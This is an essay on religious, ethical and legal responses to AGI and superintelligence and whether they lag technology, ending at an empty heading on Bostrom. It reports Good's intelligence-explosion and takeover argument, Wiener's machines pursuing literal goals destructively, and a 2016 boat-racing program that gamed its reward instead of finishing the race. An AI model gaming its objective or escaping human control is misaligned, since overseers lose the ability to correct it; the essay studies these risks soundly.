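# Religious and ethical responses to AGI and superintelligence, and whether they lag behind technical progress

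## What are AGI and superintelligence, and what does it mean to say that ethics lags behind them?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an artificial intelligence (AI) system that matches people across most intellectual tasks. A superintelligence is one that greatly outperforms people at nearly all of them. Religious bodies, theologians and ethicists have written since the 1960s about whether anyone should build such machines and what they would mean for human life, and have written far more since 2023. Critics often say this writing comes too late. Companies release new AI systems every few months, whereas a church or a parliament can take years to settle a question. Testing the critics' claim requires dating both the technology and the response, and each is harder to date than it seems.

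### Defining superintelligence and AGI

The idea of superintelligence predates the term. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good described an "ultraintelligent machine", one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". He argued that because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can. This would lead to an "intelligence explosion" that would leave human intelligence far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would therefore be the last invention people need ever make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (Müller, 2020) credits Good with first formulating the fear that machines might take over.

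Another philosopher, Bostrom (1998), gave the term its usual definition in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*: an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains" in almost every field, including scientific creativity, general wisdom and social skills. The intellect can have any physical make-up and need not be conscious. The definition excludes companies and the scientific community because, although they can do things no individual can, they are not single intellects and perform worse than one person in many fields, such as conversation. The *Statement on Superintelligence*, a public appeal from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, uses nearly the same test, describing AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". Writers have thus meant roughly the same thing by the idea for sixty years, so readers can compare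 an essay from the 1960s with a petition from the 2020s fairly directly.

AGI has no settled meaning. Musser recounts in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* that in the 1990s a small group of researchers used the term for their goal of building thinking machines, an idea most of their colleagues had given up on. They expected AGI to come before superintelligence, but people now conflate the two. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, told Musser that many who say "AGI" mean superintelligence, or are asking whether a machine is conscious or has a soul. Generality is also separate from level of ability. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models (programs that learn to predict the next word of a text) were general but barely articulate.

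Definitions of AGI differ in what they measure. OpenAI's 2018 charter defines it as a highly autonomous system that outperforms people at most economically valuable work, according to *AGI 怎样才算真的来了？* (吴, 2026), a Chinese comparison of companies' definitions. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) instead defines it as a system that matches the range and skill of a well-educated adult. The paper divides general intelligence into ten equally weighted abilities, including reasoning, memory and vision, and assesses them with tests adapted from human psychology. GPT-5, OpenAI's leading model of 2025, scored 57 per cent overall and zero for storing new long-term memories. The researcher François Chollet rejects performance as the measure and looks at how efficiently a system learns unfamiliar skills.

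An assessor can therefore reach opposite verdicts on the same system by changing the definition. In *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, Aguilera Briones (2026) tested the claim that existing systems are already AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. Using evidence from 2024 and 2025, the claim passed a standard based on task performance but failed the psychological and skill-learning standards. The result was inconclusive under the economic standard, for lack of evidence that AI was replacing labour. The individual verdicts deserve some caution because one author selected the definitions and did all the scoring, but the definitions themselves clearly differ. Aguilera Briones also doubts that better evidence will end the dispute, because each definition assumes a view of which human capacities count. If that is right, the meaning of AGI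 is partly an ethical question, on which religious traditions already hold views.

As a result, people disagree about whether AGI has arrived, and when. Agüera y Arcas and the computer scientist Peter Norvig announced in 2023 that it was already here. In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, published in *Nature* in February 2026, Chen, Belkin and colleagues argued that large language models qualify by reasonable standards. According to Johnson's account for the University of California, they described three tiers of evidence: passable conversation, expert performance across several fields, and revolutionary discovery. Models had met the first two, and Chen and colleagues thought it unfair to demand the third of a machine because few people meet it. In September 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, and the company's president, Greg Brockman, spoke of "the AGI era". Jensen Huang,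 who runs the chip company NVIDIA, declared that AGI had arrived. Neither named a definition or a test, according to the AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), which adds that no generally accepted test exists. Joscha Bach, a researcher from the term's early days, still does not call today's systems AGI. He told Musser that a truly intelligent system would learn and reason much better than people do after reading far less.

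Suppose a synod had issued a statement on AGI in January 2025. The statement would have been more than a year late if AGI dates from the 2023 announcement, but twenty months early if it dates from Brockman's remark. By Bach's standard, AGI has not yet arrived. Forecasters face the same problem, and *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) attributes much of the apparent disagreement about when AGI will come to differences of definition. It is safer to date a response against a particular system or capability than against "AGI".

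By late 2026 the strongest AI systems surpass nearly everyone at some kinds of intellectual work but remain weaker than people at others. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture of 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers. *Anthropic Mathematician Claims He’s Solved the Riemann Hypothesis Using Claude* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that he found it by working with Claude, Anthropic's AI model. The proof is written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and a day later the people who maintain Lean certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean community blog, 2026). Also on 20 November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented new measurements from METR, an organisation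 that tests AI models and rates a task's difficulty by how long human testers take to finish it. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that models continue to improve quickly at work that a computer can check, such as coding, but do worse where success depends on judgement. For example, models designed tests for METR's staff, who found none of them useful, and models graded philosophical arguments less well than people did. Systems with those weaknesses are not yet superintelligent in Bostrom's sense, which requires general wisdom as well as mathematical ability.

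### Four stages of response

Deliberation is reasoned discussion, by a community or institution, of what ought to be done. Müller helps narrow its scope by counting a problem as part of the ethics of AI only if people do not readily know the right thing to do. Using AI to steal is not in itself such a problem, but whether doing so might be permissible in some circumstance is. By the same reasoning, deliberation about AGI includes asking whether anyone may build it, but not predicting the year it will arrive.

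A community's response to a technology can pass through four stages, and it may be late at one stage but not at another. The first is attention, when someone notices that a development raises a moral question, as I. J. Good had done for superintelligence by 1965.

Analysis follows when someone sets out the arguments and answers objections. One example is the dispute over whether a superintelligence would be morally good. Müller explains that writers in the tradition of Immanuel Kant have held that a more rational being would understand morality better and be better able to act on it. Bostrom and others reply that intelligence and moral goals are independent, so a very capable system could pursue almost any aim. Someone who had noticed superintelligence but not analysed it would not know that the case for danger depends on the second view.

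At the third stage, an institution takes an official position that its members and critics can cite. The fourth stage is a binding rule that a court or regulator can enforce. The European Union's 2016 data protection regulation is an example from a related field. Even a binding rule may have little effect at first. Müller notes that anyone who wants to enforce one against a technology company must identify the responsible legal entity, prove what it did, perhaps prove intent, and find a court that accepts the case.

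The stages can be decades apart, as they were for in vitro fertilisation, in which doctors fertilise a human egg outside the body. Pope Pius XII condemned experiments of this kind in 1956, twenty-two years before the first child conceived this way, Louise Brown, was born in England in July 1978. The Protestant theologian Paul Ramsey published a detailed moral argument against the technique in a leading American medical journal in 1972. A British government committee under the philosopher Mary Warnock reported in 1984, and Parliament passed a law to license clinics and embryo research in 1990, twelve years after Brown's birth. The Catholic Church took its position long before Ramsey's analysis and most of the academic debate. An institution that already has a settled teaching on a subject, such as procreation, can extend it to a new technique without waiting for scholars.

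### Who responds

Five kinds of community appear in the literature on AGI, and they differ in which stages they can reach. Religious authorities, such as popes, bishops' conferences and councils of Islamic jurists, can commit an institution to a position, and some can make rules that bind their own members, though not an AI company. Academic theologians and secular ethicists (mostly university philosophers) can analyse a question in depth years ahead of events, but they speak only for themselves. Campaign groups can take a position within weeks because they need to persuade only their supporters. Only lawmakers can make rules that courts will enforce against a developer.

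These communities sometimes act together. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) reported that the Future of Life Institute published its statement on 22 October 2025 with the support of Hinton, a pioneer of the methods behind modern AI, the Duke and Duchess of Sussex and the political strategist Steve Bannon. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) reports that faith leaders signed too. The signatories want a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in". More than 71,000 people have now signed. In the terms used above, the statement is an early position, because it came before superintelligence was built, but not a rule, because no court can hold a company to it.

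### The strong and weak forms of the claim

The claim that ethics lags behind AI has a strong form and a weak form. In the strong form, by the time any community has noticed a development, let alone analysed it, the technology has moved on. In the weak form, communities notice and analyse developments in time, and only official positions and binding rules are late. If the strong form is true, moral thinkers need to start sooner or think faster, whereas if the weak form is true, much of the thinking already exists and the difficulty is getting institutions to act on it.

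Good and Bostrom are an obvious problem for the strong form, since both wrote decades before any system came near what they described. Its defenders can answer that early writers analysed a machine they had imagined, and that such work does not count as a response to the machines companies later built. Bostrom's paper partly supports this answer. He spends many pages on copying the brain and warns that backpropagation, a method of training artificial neural networks, scales poorly to large ones. Engineers now use that method to train the largest language models. But Bostrom's definition deliberately left open how anyone would build a superintelligence, so an argument that rests only on the definition is unaffected by changes in the engineering. Because parts of an early analysis can remain sound after others become outdated, its date alone does not settle whether it came in time.

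The weak form fits what Müller observed in 2020. Governments, parliaments and industry groups had by then published many reports on AI ethics, but very little policy had followed. On privacy and manipulation, policy was "struggling to catch up with technical and social developments". That evidence concerns harms from existing data systems, not AGI. Müller also remarks that nuclear power, cars and plastics prompted ethical discussion and efforts at control "usually only once some damage is done". If that applies to the discussion as much as to the control, it is closer to the strong form. In vitro fertilisation fits this pattern for control but not for discussion.

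How late a rule can safely come also depends on its purpose. Parliament could still regulate fertility clinics twelve years after the first birth because the law could still reach them. Legislators may likewise restrict the uses of an AGI that companies have already released. A ban on building superintelligence, however, has to take effect before anyone builds one. If Good was right about how quickly such a machine could improve itself, there might be little opportunity afterwards to make up for the lack of a ban.

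## Why would moral and legal deliberation fall behind technology?

Since the 1920s, sociologists, philosophers and lawyers have disagreed about why institutions fall behind technology. Some think institutions move too slowly. Others think that nobody can foresee what a new technology will do, or that people lack the concepts to describe it. The disagreement has practical consequences for AI, because faster legislation and better forecasting would each address only one of these problems.

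### Cultural lag

In 1922 the American sociologist William Ogburn divided culture into material things, such as factories and machines, and the customs, beliefs, laws and governments through which people adjust to them. When material conditions change, the adjustments usually change too, but later. Ogburn called this delay a cultural lag. While it lasts, people live by rules that suited the old conditions better than the new ones.

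Ogburn's main test case was industrial accidents. Work with hand tools had injured few people, but by one estimate accidents in American industry killed about 28,000 in 1917. Under the old law an injured worker had to sue the employer, which was slow and expensive. From about 1910 American states began to replace these lawsuits with nearly automatic compensation, a scheme that Germany had introduced in 1884. Since the idea had already been available, Ogburn looked for other causes of delay. Most state legislatures met only every two years. One class needed the reform, but the whole society had to enact it, and other people would bear much of the cost. Groups also strongly approve of their established ways of doing things, above all their morals, and resist changing them.

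Ogburn thought such delays would be a problem mainly in modern times, when change is frequent. According to the profile *William Fielding Ogburn*, he expected inventions to multiply because each one adds to the elements that inventors can combine, so the number of possible combinations grows faster and faster. Applied to AI, his theory predicts that rules will come late even when good proposals exist, and latest where the people harmed have little influence over those who would pay to prevent the harm. This prediction is close to the weak form of the claim that ethics lags.

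Religion fits the theory less well. Ogburn considered it only partly an adjustment to material conditions, and he allowed that religion can also influence those conditions, as when a taboo stops people from eating certain animals. A church that keeps its teaching unchanged while technology advances is therefore not necessarily lagging, because the teaching may never have been an adjustment to technology.

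Measuring a lag also takes a moral judgement. Ogburn put the delay in American forest conservation at 25 years or more, but only after deciding that the country should have started around 1875. He admitted that such dates are hard to establish and that a proposed reform does not prove a lag, since the reform may be a bad one. According to *Theoretical inertia in American sociology*, critics attacked the concept as subjective, and it remained popular partly because it let social scientists take sides while appearing impartial. Calling the response to AGI late likewise assumes that some response was due by a certain date, so a person who thinks AGI needs no special rules will see no delay.

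### Jonas on power and foresight

Ogburn mostly discussed changes that people could see once they had happened. The philosopher Hans Jonas thought modern technology had made it dangerous to wait until then. In *Technology and Responsibility*, an address to a congress of scholars of religion, Jonas (1972) argued that earlier ethics had dealt with people who shared a place and a time. The effects of an action came soon and close by, so anyone of good will could know enough to act well. The effects of modern technology reach across the planet and into the distant future. They accumulate, and many are irreversible. Each round of change also alters the conditions for the next, so past experience gives little guidance.

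Jonas concluded that "predictive knowledge falls behind the technical knowledge" that gives people their power to act. On this account, deliberation would lag even with efficient institutions, because people can do more than they can foresee. He also argued that "the non-existent has no lobby," since governments answer to present interests and future generations cannot complain or vote.

Another cause, according to Jonas, is that modern science taught people to see nature, and then themselves, as free of value, and so weakened the basis for norms. He doubted that ethics could cope with the powers of modern technology without some sense of the sacred, yet he said that religion "as a soul-determining force" was no longer available to help. Religious bodies have written a lot about AI since 2023, which counts against him if he meant that they would have nothing to offer, but doesn't refute him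 if he meant that their teaching no longer governs what most people do.

Jonas responded by treating ignorance as a reason for restraint. In a later book he turned this into a rule, quoted in *The Heuristics of Fear* (Franzini Tibaldeo, 2015), that gives priority to "the Bad over the Good Prognosis". Jonas believed that people find out what they value by imagining its loss, so moral philosophers should consult fears before wishes. For superintelligence, the rule means that a serious forecast of human extinction outweighs an equally serious forecast of cured diseases. Ethicists could then reach a judgement before any such machine exists.

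The rule works less well when there are bad forecasts on both sides. Suppose building a superintelligence might destroy humanity, but without one people might fail to stop an engineered plague. Either course might violate Jonas's basic command, "Do not compromise the conditions for an indefinite continuation of humanity on earth". Choosing between them requires some idea of how likely each disaster is, and Jonas thought people lacked that knowledge.

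Critics can also point to prophecies of doom that failed. Claremont Review of Books' *Technology Philosophy and Faith* gives Jonas's reply that "the prophecy of doom is made to avert its coming", so it would be unjust to mock the alarmists afterwards. That is a fair defense of warnings that people heeded, but it doesn't help distinguish them from warnings that were simply wrong.

### The Collingridge dilemma

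In 1980 David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, gave the best-known account of the difficulty. While a technology is young and people could still control it, "not enough can be known about its harmful social consequences" to justify doing so. By the time those consequences are apparent, "control has become costly and slow" (both quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*).

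The lack of knowledge arises because a technology's effects depend on how people use it, and they have not started yet. The lack of power arises later, once companies have invested and customers have changed their habits, because both then have reasons to resist control. A country that has built its suburbs around the car cannot easily restrict driving, whatever it learns about exhaust fumes. If the dilemma holds for AI, nobody will know enough about a general-purpose model before release, because its users will discover many of the uses, and schools, businesses and investors will depend on it by the time the harms are clear. Collingridge expected late control to be expensive, but it might be impossible after an intelligence explosion of the kind Good described.

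Regulators with incomplete knowledge face a related problem. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article, describes an argument by Ludwig, Hilborn and Walters that because nobody knows exactly how many fish a fleet can safely catch, political pressure leads officials to resolve the uncertainty in favour of a larger catch. Governments that want the revenue from AI could interpret ambiguous safety evidence in the same way.

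The same article tests the dilemma against some forty years of risk regulation and rejects its most extreme version. Regulators often started late and then caught up. Manufacturers put millions of polluting cars on the road before anyone cleaned them up, but engineers already understood exhaust gases, and the case for control grew stronger as traffic increased. In nuclear power and aviation, people knew little about rare disasters, but a few expert organisations could build in several layers of protection. In the early 1970s, biologists halted some recombinant DNA experiments while experts assessed the danger, then resumed them under stricter laboratory rules.

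These successes carry over only partly to AI. The article places AI among technologies defined so loosely that one name covers many different activities and risks. Rules written for the whole category can restrict harmless work and miss dangerous work, as early attempts to ban cloning did. Biologists could pause their work because they formed a small community that relied heavily on public money, whereas private companies fund most of the leading work on AI. Moral and legal deliberation also has to catch up before anything irreversible happens. The article concedes that where experts know almost nothing about an extreme risk, a good outcome may have been luck.

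Genus and Stirling complain that scholars cite Collingridge's dilemma far more often than they engage with his remedies. Collingridge advised societies to keep several technical options open, to prefer technologies whose mistakes they can correct, and to avoid depending on a few very large installations. He also thought people could avoid big mistakes by learning from similar decisions, even when they know little about the particular technology. That view supports early writers on superintelligence such as Good and Bostrom.

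Collingridge's preference for small units is harder to apply. According to *Social Control of Technological Risks*, regulators managed nuclear power well partly because they had few sites to watch. Many small AI developers would leave society with more options, but a handful of large ones would be easier to supervise, and Collingridge's advice does not settle which matters more.

### The policy vacuum

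The causes of delay discussed so far are slow institutions, poor foresight and entrenched interests. The philosopher James Moor added a conceptual cause. In *What Is Computer Ethics?* (1985), he wrote that computers give people new choices for which no policy exists or the existing policy seems inadequate. He called this a policy vacuum. Applying an ethical theory often fails to fill it, because people also lack clear concepts for understanding the case, which he called a conceptual vacuum.

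Moor's example was the protection of computer programs. A program might be the expression of an idea, which copyright traditionally protects, or a process, which patents protect. It might also be more like an idea that nobody can own. Lawmakers have to decide what a program is before they can write a sensible rule, and their answer even affects the facts, such as when two programs count as the same.

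He expected vacuums to keep appearing because of what he called the logical malleability of computers. People can shape a computer to do any activity they can describe as inputs, outputs and logical steps. They first ask how well it does a familiar job, but once it has become part of the job, they have to ask what the job is. For instance, American television networks had used computers to announce the winner of a presidential election while people in more than half the states were still voting. This changed the question from how efficiently computers count votes to what makes an election fair.

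On Moor's account, a new vacuum should appear whenever AI systems acquire a new ability, and acting quickly may not help. A parliament could pass a law on AGI within a month and still not know what the law covers, because the dispute over the definition of AGI is a conceptual vacuum. But Moor, like Müller, excluded cases in which the right answer is already clear, such as a burglar's theft of office computers. Counting every misuse of AI as a gap in ethics would make deliberation look further behind than it is.

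### The pacing problem

Lawyers usually call this difficulty the pacing problem. *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight* (Marchant, Allenby and Herkert, 2011) collects work by lawyers, ethicists and engineers on how to deal with it. In his chapter, Gary Marchant finds that computing power and the ability to read DNA have grown exponentially, while legislatures, regulatory agencies and courts have become slower in recent decades.

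Marchant also complains that lawmakers write as though technology and knowledge stood still. The United States Congress tied clean-air requirements to a particular ozone standard, although the same statute obliged the Environmental Protection Agency to keep updating that standard. Once the agency did so, enforcing the original requirements would have been absurd, a problem that anyone who expected science to advance could have foreseen.

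In Ogburn's theory, a delay can end when institutions adapt, and Collingridge's dilemma concerns one technology at a time. Marchant, by contrast, predicts that the gap will widen from one technology to the next. AI would be an extreme case if AI systems speed up the research that produces their successors while the legislative calendar stays the same.

Ethics can fall behind as well as law. In the volume's introduction, Andrew Askland warns that ethics can decay into "empty platitudes" when its practitioners do not know the relevant facts. The philosopher Peter French makes the stronger argument in the foreword that utilitarians cannot work out what would produce the greatest happiness for the greatest number when nobody knows how many people a new technology will affect or how. French thinks followers of Kant are no better off, because without knowing the effects they cannot tell whether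 they are using people merely as means.

French's point about utilitarians is strong, but he is less convincing on Kant. If nobody knows whether a machine will kill many people, that uncertainty can itself be a reason not to expose people to the risk without their consent. This duty does not depend on an accurate forecast, and neither do many religious duties.

Marchant thinks society can either slow the technology down or make governance adapt faster. He doubts the first option because slowing a technology also delays its benefits. If one government tries it alone, developers elsewhere can also carry on. He therefore concentrates on quicker and more flexible governance, such as specialist courts and laws that expire unless legislators renew them. Proposals to pause AI are examples of the first option, while soft law, meaning codes and standards that no court enforces directly, is an example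 of the second.

### Is law really behind?

Sheila Jasanoff, a scholar of science, technology and law, argues that law shapes technology from the start rather than following behind it. Patents determine what inventors can own, liability rules affect which risks a company will take, and public funding determines which research happens at all. She also objects to the political effect of calling lag inevitable. If everyone accepts that law must arrive late, the people who build a technology make the early choices alone, and lawmakers can only react.

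Part of the objection has support in the pacing literature. In the volume by Marchant and colleagues, Daniel Sarewitz observes that governments largely exempt the pursuit of technological change from democratic decision. If so, they could also end the exemption, which would make some of the delay a choice. Askland's introduction also cites Jasanoff's own model for the use of scientific advice, in which scientists and the public negotiate technical policy and neither has the final word.

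Defenders of the pacing problem have a good reply to her first point. Law can shape a technology in general without answering a particular question about it. For example, patent law may encourage a company to invest in AI without specifying how a regulator should test a dangerous model. Her second point applies to only some of the people who speak of lag. Askland considers whether society should accept the gap and get used to it, and argues that the drawbacks would be too great. Her point does apply to a developer who cites the law's slowness as a reason not to wait for it.

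Other critics accuse lag theorists of technological determinism, the view that technology develops by its own internal logic and society then has to adjust. These critics argue that people choose what to fund, build and sell, so a theory that starts with the technology leaves out the most important decisions. The charge fits some passages well, such as French's prediction that the delay will "grow exponentially" if people allow it to increase, until both ethics and law become irrelevant.

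It fits Ogburn less well, since he denied that material change always comes first. He thought people could in principle prepare their rules in advance, but that this would take a very high degree of planning, prediction and control. Not all the contributors to Marchant's volume accept determinism either. Deborah Johnson argues that technologies can still be influenced early in their development, so ethicists who engage then can affect the design. David Rejeski wants policymakers to evolve together with technology instead of just trying to move faster.

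The lag can also be explained without technological determinism. When several companies and countries compete to build AGI, each may expect the others to continue if it stops. The technology then seems to each of them to advance on its own, although people are making every decision. In that case the delay is real, but it comes from the competition, which agreements among the competitors could in principle change.

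### Copyright as a test case

The two sides can describe the same events in copyright law very differently. Developers train large language models on huge quantities of text, including copyrighted books and newspaper articles. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and the *New York Times* sued the company in December 2023. In a suit by authors against Anthropic, the American federal judge William Alsup ruled in June 2025 that training a model on their books was fair use, which permits some copying without permission. He also ruled that building a permanent library of pirated copies was not fair use. Anthropic later agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle the authors' claims.

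On the lag reading, copyright law was designed for printers and had to be applied to a machine its drafters had never imagined. This is a clear example of Moor's conceptual vacuum, because nobody had settled whether training a model is more like copying a book or reading it. By the time a judge answered, companies had trained several generations of models and millions of people were using them. Collingridge would have expected the remedy to be payment for past copying, since withdrawing the models would by then have disrupted all their users.

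On Jasanoff's reading, the relevant law already existed. Congress wrote fair use into statute in 1976, and in 2015 an appeals court held that Google could scan millions of books to make them searchable. Developers therefore had grounds to expect that courts would accept some large-scale copying. In 2019, the European Union passed a directive that allows people to analyse text by computer if they have lawful access to it, unless the rights holder objects. Copyright also affected how developers worked. Anthropic bought and scanned millions of printed books, a slow and costly way to obtain text that it had already found free on pirate sites.

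The second reading is right that there was never a period without law, since, in terms of the four stages, a binding rule existed before the technology did. But the first is right that the authoritative decision on how that rule applied, which developers and authors most needed, came years after the training had begun. The European directive complicates matters because legislators acted before the public had seen a chatbot write a passable article. They avoided acting too late, but were exposed to the other problem Collingridge described, acting with too little knowledge.

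The example also shows a limit of Jasanoff's argument when applied to superintelligence. Copyright affects what material developers may use and what they must pay for it, but a company that had licensed every book it used could still build a superintelligence without breaking copyright law. Export controls on computer chips bear more directly on who may build one. The United States restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022, a month before ChatGPT appeared. Officials were trying to limit what a rival country could build, and did not settle whether any country should build a superintelligence.

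## How early did theologians and ethicists take up superintelligent machines?

Mathematicians had been raising the moral problem of superintelligence for seventy years by the time of ChatGPT's release on 30 November 2022. That release is a convenient cut-off because few members of the public had until then used a machine that could converse on almost any subject. The strong form of the lag claim implies that nobody analysed the problem until companies had built something close to a superintelligent machine. *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?* (Wilks, 2019) quotes a 1951 warning from Alan Turing, a founder of computer science, that a thinking machine "might think more intelligently than we do". *AI Risk & Opportunity*, a timeline by Muehlhauser (2012), adds Turing's prediction from the same year that people should at some stage expect machines "to take control". Turing suggested little remedy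 beyond switching off the power, so he raised the problem without analysing it much.

### Wiener's literal-minded machines

Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and living things. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) rejected the common belief that a machine can do only what its makers put into it and so must always remain under their control. His evidence was a checkers (draughts) program that Arthur Samuel had written at IBM. It scored each possible move on factors such as the number of pieces and their freedom to move, and it adjusted the weight of each factor after reviewing its past games. After 10 to 20 hours of play, it could beat Samuel, who had written its learning method but could not foresee the strategy it would develop.

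The article also contains an early version of the claim that ethics lags behind technology. Wiener wrote that because machines work so much faster than people, human criticism of them "may be ineffective until long after it is relevant". He imagined a bottle factory programmed for maximum output, whose owner goes bankrupt from unsold bottles before learning that production should have stopped six months earlier. On this view, people have to decide what they want a machine to do before they start it, because they may be unable to intervene once it is running.

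Wiener's *God and Golem, Inc.* (1964) developed these ideas alongside questions from religion. Samuel's program reminded Wiener of the Book of Job and *Paradise Lost*, in which God contends with the Devil, one of his own creatures. Wiener argued that such a contest would be pointless if God were strictly omnipotent. But in his view, a programmer's loss to his own checkers program showed that a limited creator can play a real game with its creation. He also argued that machines can make other machines in their own image, meaning an "operative image" that does what the original does, whether or not it looks the same.

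Wiener's moral argument drew on older ideas of sorcery. In W. W. Jacobs's story *The Monkey's Paw*, a couple wish on a talisman for £200 and receive it as compensation for their son's death in a factory accident. Wiener expected learning machines to carry out instructions just as literally. A machine set to win a war game would pursue victory even if that meant exterminating its own side, unless its programmers had included survival in the definition of victory. Fail-safe devices would not solve the problem, because engineers can design them only against dangers they have already recognised. He condemned "gadget worshipers", who admire machines partly because machines let them avoid responsibility for terrible decisions. He proposed keeping people inside the system as critics. A translating machine, for example, could offer several versions of a sentence for an expert to choose from.

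In 2016 OpenAI demonstrated the problem on a small scale. Its researchers trained a program to play a boat-racing game and rewarded it for points, assuming that a program that scored well would also finish the race. Instead, the program drove its boat in circles around a lagoon, where it hit the same targets, repeatedly caught fire, and scored about 20 per cent more than human players. Wiener's argument applies to this simple program as well as to a superintelligence, because it depends only on a machine acting too quickly or too obscurely for people to correct it.

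According to Brain Pickings, Wiener's *God and Golem* won a posthumous National Book Award in the category of science, philosophy and religion. But a reviewer for The Harvard Crimson complained in May 1964 that Wiener treated religion "only secondarily". The complaint is fair, because he used religious stories to explain a problem in engineering and ethics and did not ask what any church should teach about it.

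### Good's intelligence explosion

I. J. Good was working towards his argument by 1959. In a report that year, quoted by the writer Pablo Stafforini, he wrote that machines designing better machines might bring about either a utopia or human extermination, and that the important thing was to give them "the aim of serving human beings". Good (1962) sketched a route in which engineers would first build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, then spend much more to reach that of a human baby, and a little more to reach that of the baby Newton. They could then teach the machine how it worked and ask it to design a larger and more economical one.

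The full argument appeared as *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). With its unstated step filled in, it runs as follows:

1. An ultraintelligent machine can far surpass any person at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. Therefore an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than any person can.
4. Those machines could design still better ones, and each round would bring a large enough gain for the process to continue.
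5. Therefore there would be an intelligence explosion, which would leave human intelligence far behind.
6. Therefore people need never invent anything else, provided that the first such machine is docile enough to tell them how to control it.

Good's conclusion that the machine could out-design any person follows from his definition. The explosion depends on the size of the later gains, which he took for granted. If each generation of machines is 10 per cent more capable than the last, capability doubles about every seven generations and grows without limit. If the gain instead halves each time, from 10 per cent to 5 and then 2.5, capability levels off about 21 per cent above that of the first machine. Good's premises do not determine which of these would happen, or how long each generation would take.

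The definition also compares the machine with "any man", but thousands of people work together to design a modern computer chip. A machine could be better than each of them but worse than all of them together. One possible answer, from Yampolskiy (2015), is that AGIs could be cheap to copy even if the first was expensive to develop, so one superior designer could soon become thousands.

Good opened his paper by declaring that human survival depends on building a superintelligent machine early. He thought it "more probable than not" that one would be built in the twentieth century (quoted in organism.earth's collection of his quotations), but this forecast was wrong. James Barrat reports in *Our Final Invention* (2013) that Good, in autobiographical notes from 1998, suspected that "survival" in his opening sentence should be replaced by "extinction".

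### Theologians and robot builders

In the 1990s the theologian Anne Foerst worked at MIT's Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, among the engineers building a humanoid robot called Cog. It had a head, torso, arms and hands, but no central processor. Its builders believed that human intelligence develops only in a human-like body and through interaction with other people, so they set out to teach it the skills of a newborn, such as making eye contact and grasping objects.

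Visitors often felt uneasy with the humanoid robot Cog, and critics listed things that machines would never be able to do. Foerst (1998), in *Cog, a Humanoid Robot, and the Question of the Image of God*, thought this strategy would fail, because the list shrinks whenever engineers explain or reproduce another human ability. She based human dignity instead on the biblical teaching that God made human beings in his own image. Many Christian writers had identified that image with reason, but Foerst read it as God's promise to begin and keep up a relationship with people. She called it a "performative", the philosopher J. L. Austin's term for words that do something by being spoken, as "I promise" does. On this view, no robot could threaten human dignity, however capable it became, and building one could even express the creativity that God gave to people.

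Two replies appeared in the journal *Zygon* three months later, and Foerst responded to them that September, according to Counterbalance, a website on science and religion. Gerhart and Russell objected that if a robot needs a human body to relate to people, then people may need some embodied likeness to God to relate to God, and a promise alone would not be enough. They also thought Foerst's account made meetings between people and robots sound more religious than meetings between people and God.

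Noreen Herzfeld, a computer scientist who also writes theology, asked what people are trying to copy when they build AI. Her publisher describes Herzfeld's *In Our Image* (2002) as the first extensive theological engagement with the field. The accompanying article, Herzfeld (2002), *Creating in Our Own Image*, sets out three interpretations of the image of God and matches each with a kind of AI:

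| What the image of God is | Corresponding approach to AI | Herzfeld's difficulty with it |
|---|---|---|
| A property of each person, usually reason | Programs that manipulate symbols by rules | They fail at things a two-year-old can do, such as following a simple story |
| A function, ruling the earth as God's deputy | Programs that complete a task by any method, such as IBM's chess computer Deep Blue | People who value themselves for what they do will fear replacement |
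| Relationship with God and other people | Turing's test of conversation, and robots such as Cog | A machine may become a substitute for God and neighbour |

Herzfeld preferred the relational interpretation, which she took from the Swiss theologian Karl Barth. To show the weakness of the functional interpretation, she gave the example of a 93-year-old friend who could do very little but was still a person in the image of God. For Barth, a real encounter requires each party to be open to the other, speak and listen, give and accept help, and do so gladly. Herzfeld thought a machine would need self-consciousness and free will to meet this standard.

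She wrote that no computer had come close to passing Turing's test, in which a judge exchanges written messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. In 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, of the University of California, San Diego, found that judges took OpenAI's GPT-4.5 for the human 73 per cent of the time when it was told to adopt a persona. Her analysis still holds because it treats conversation as only one condition of relationship, and her warning about machines as substitutes for other people applies to more machines now than in 2002.

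Foerst and Herzfeld both wrote long before ChatGPT, but neither said much about superintelligence. Foerst asked why stories about artificial people so often end in rebellion, and attributed this to human anxieties. Herzfeld opened with predictions that robots might replace humanity by 2030 or 2040, then reassured readers that they "very likely have much longer than thirty or forty years". The thirty years end in 2032, so it is too early to say she was wrong. Her expectation did affect her focus, which was mainly on what AI means for human self-understanding. She said little about how to control a machine more capable than its makers, or whether anyone should build one.

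### Bostrom and the problem of control

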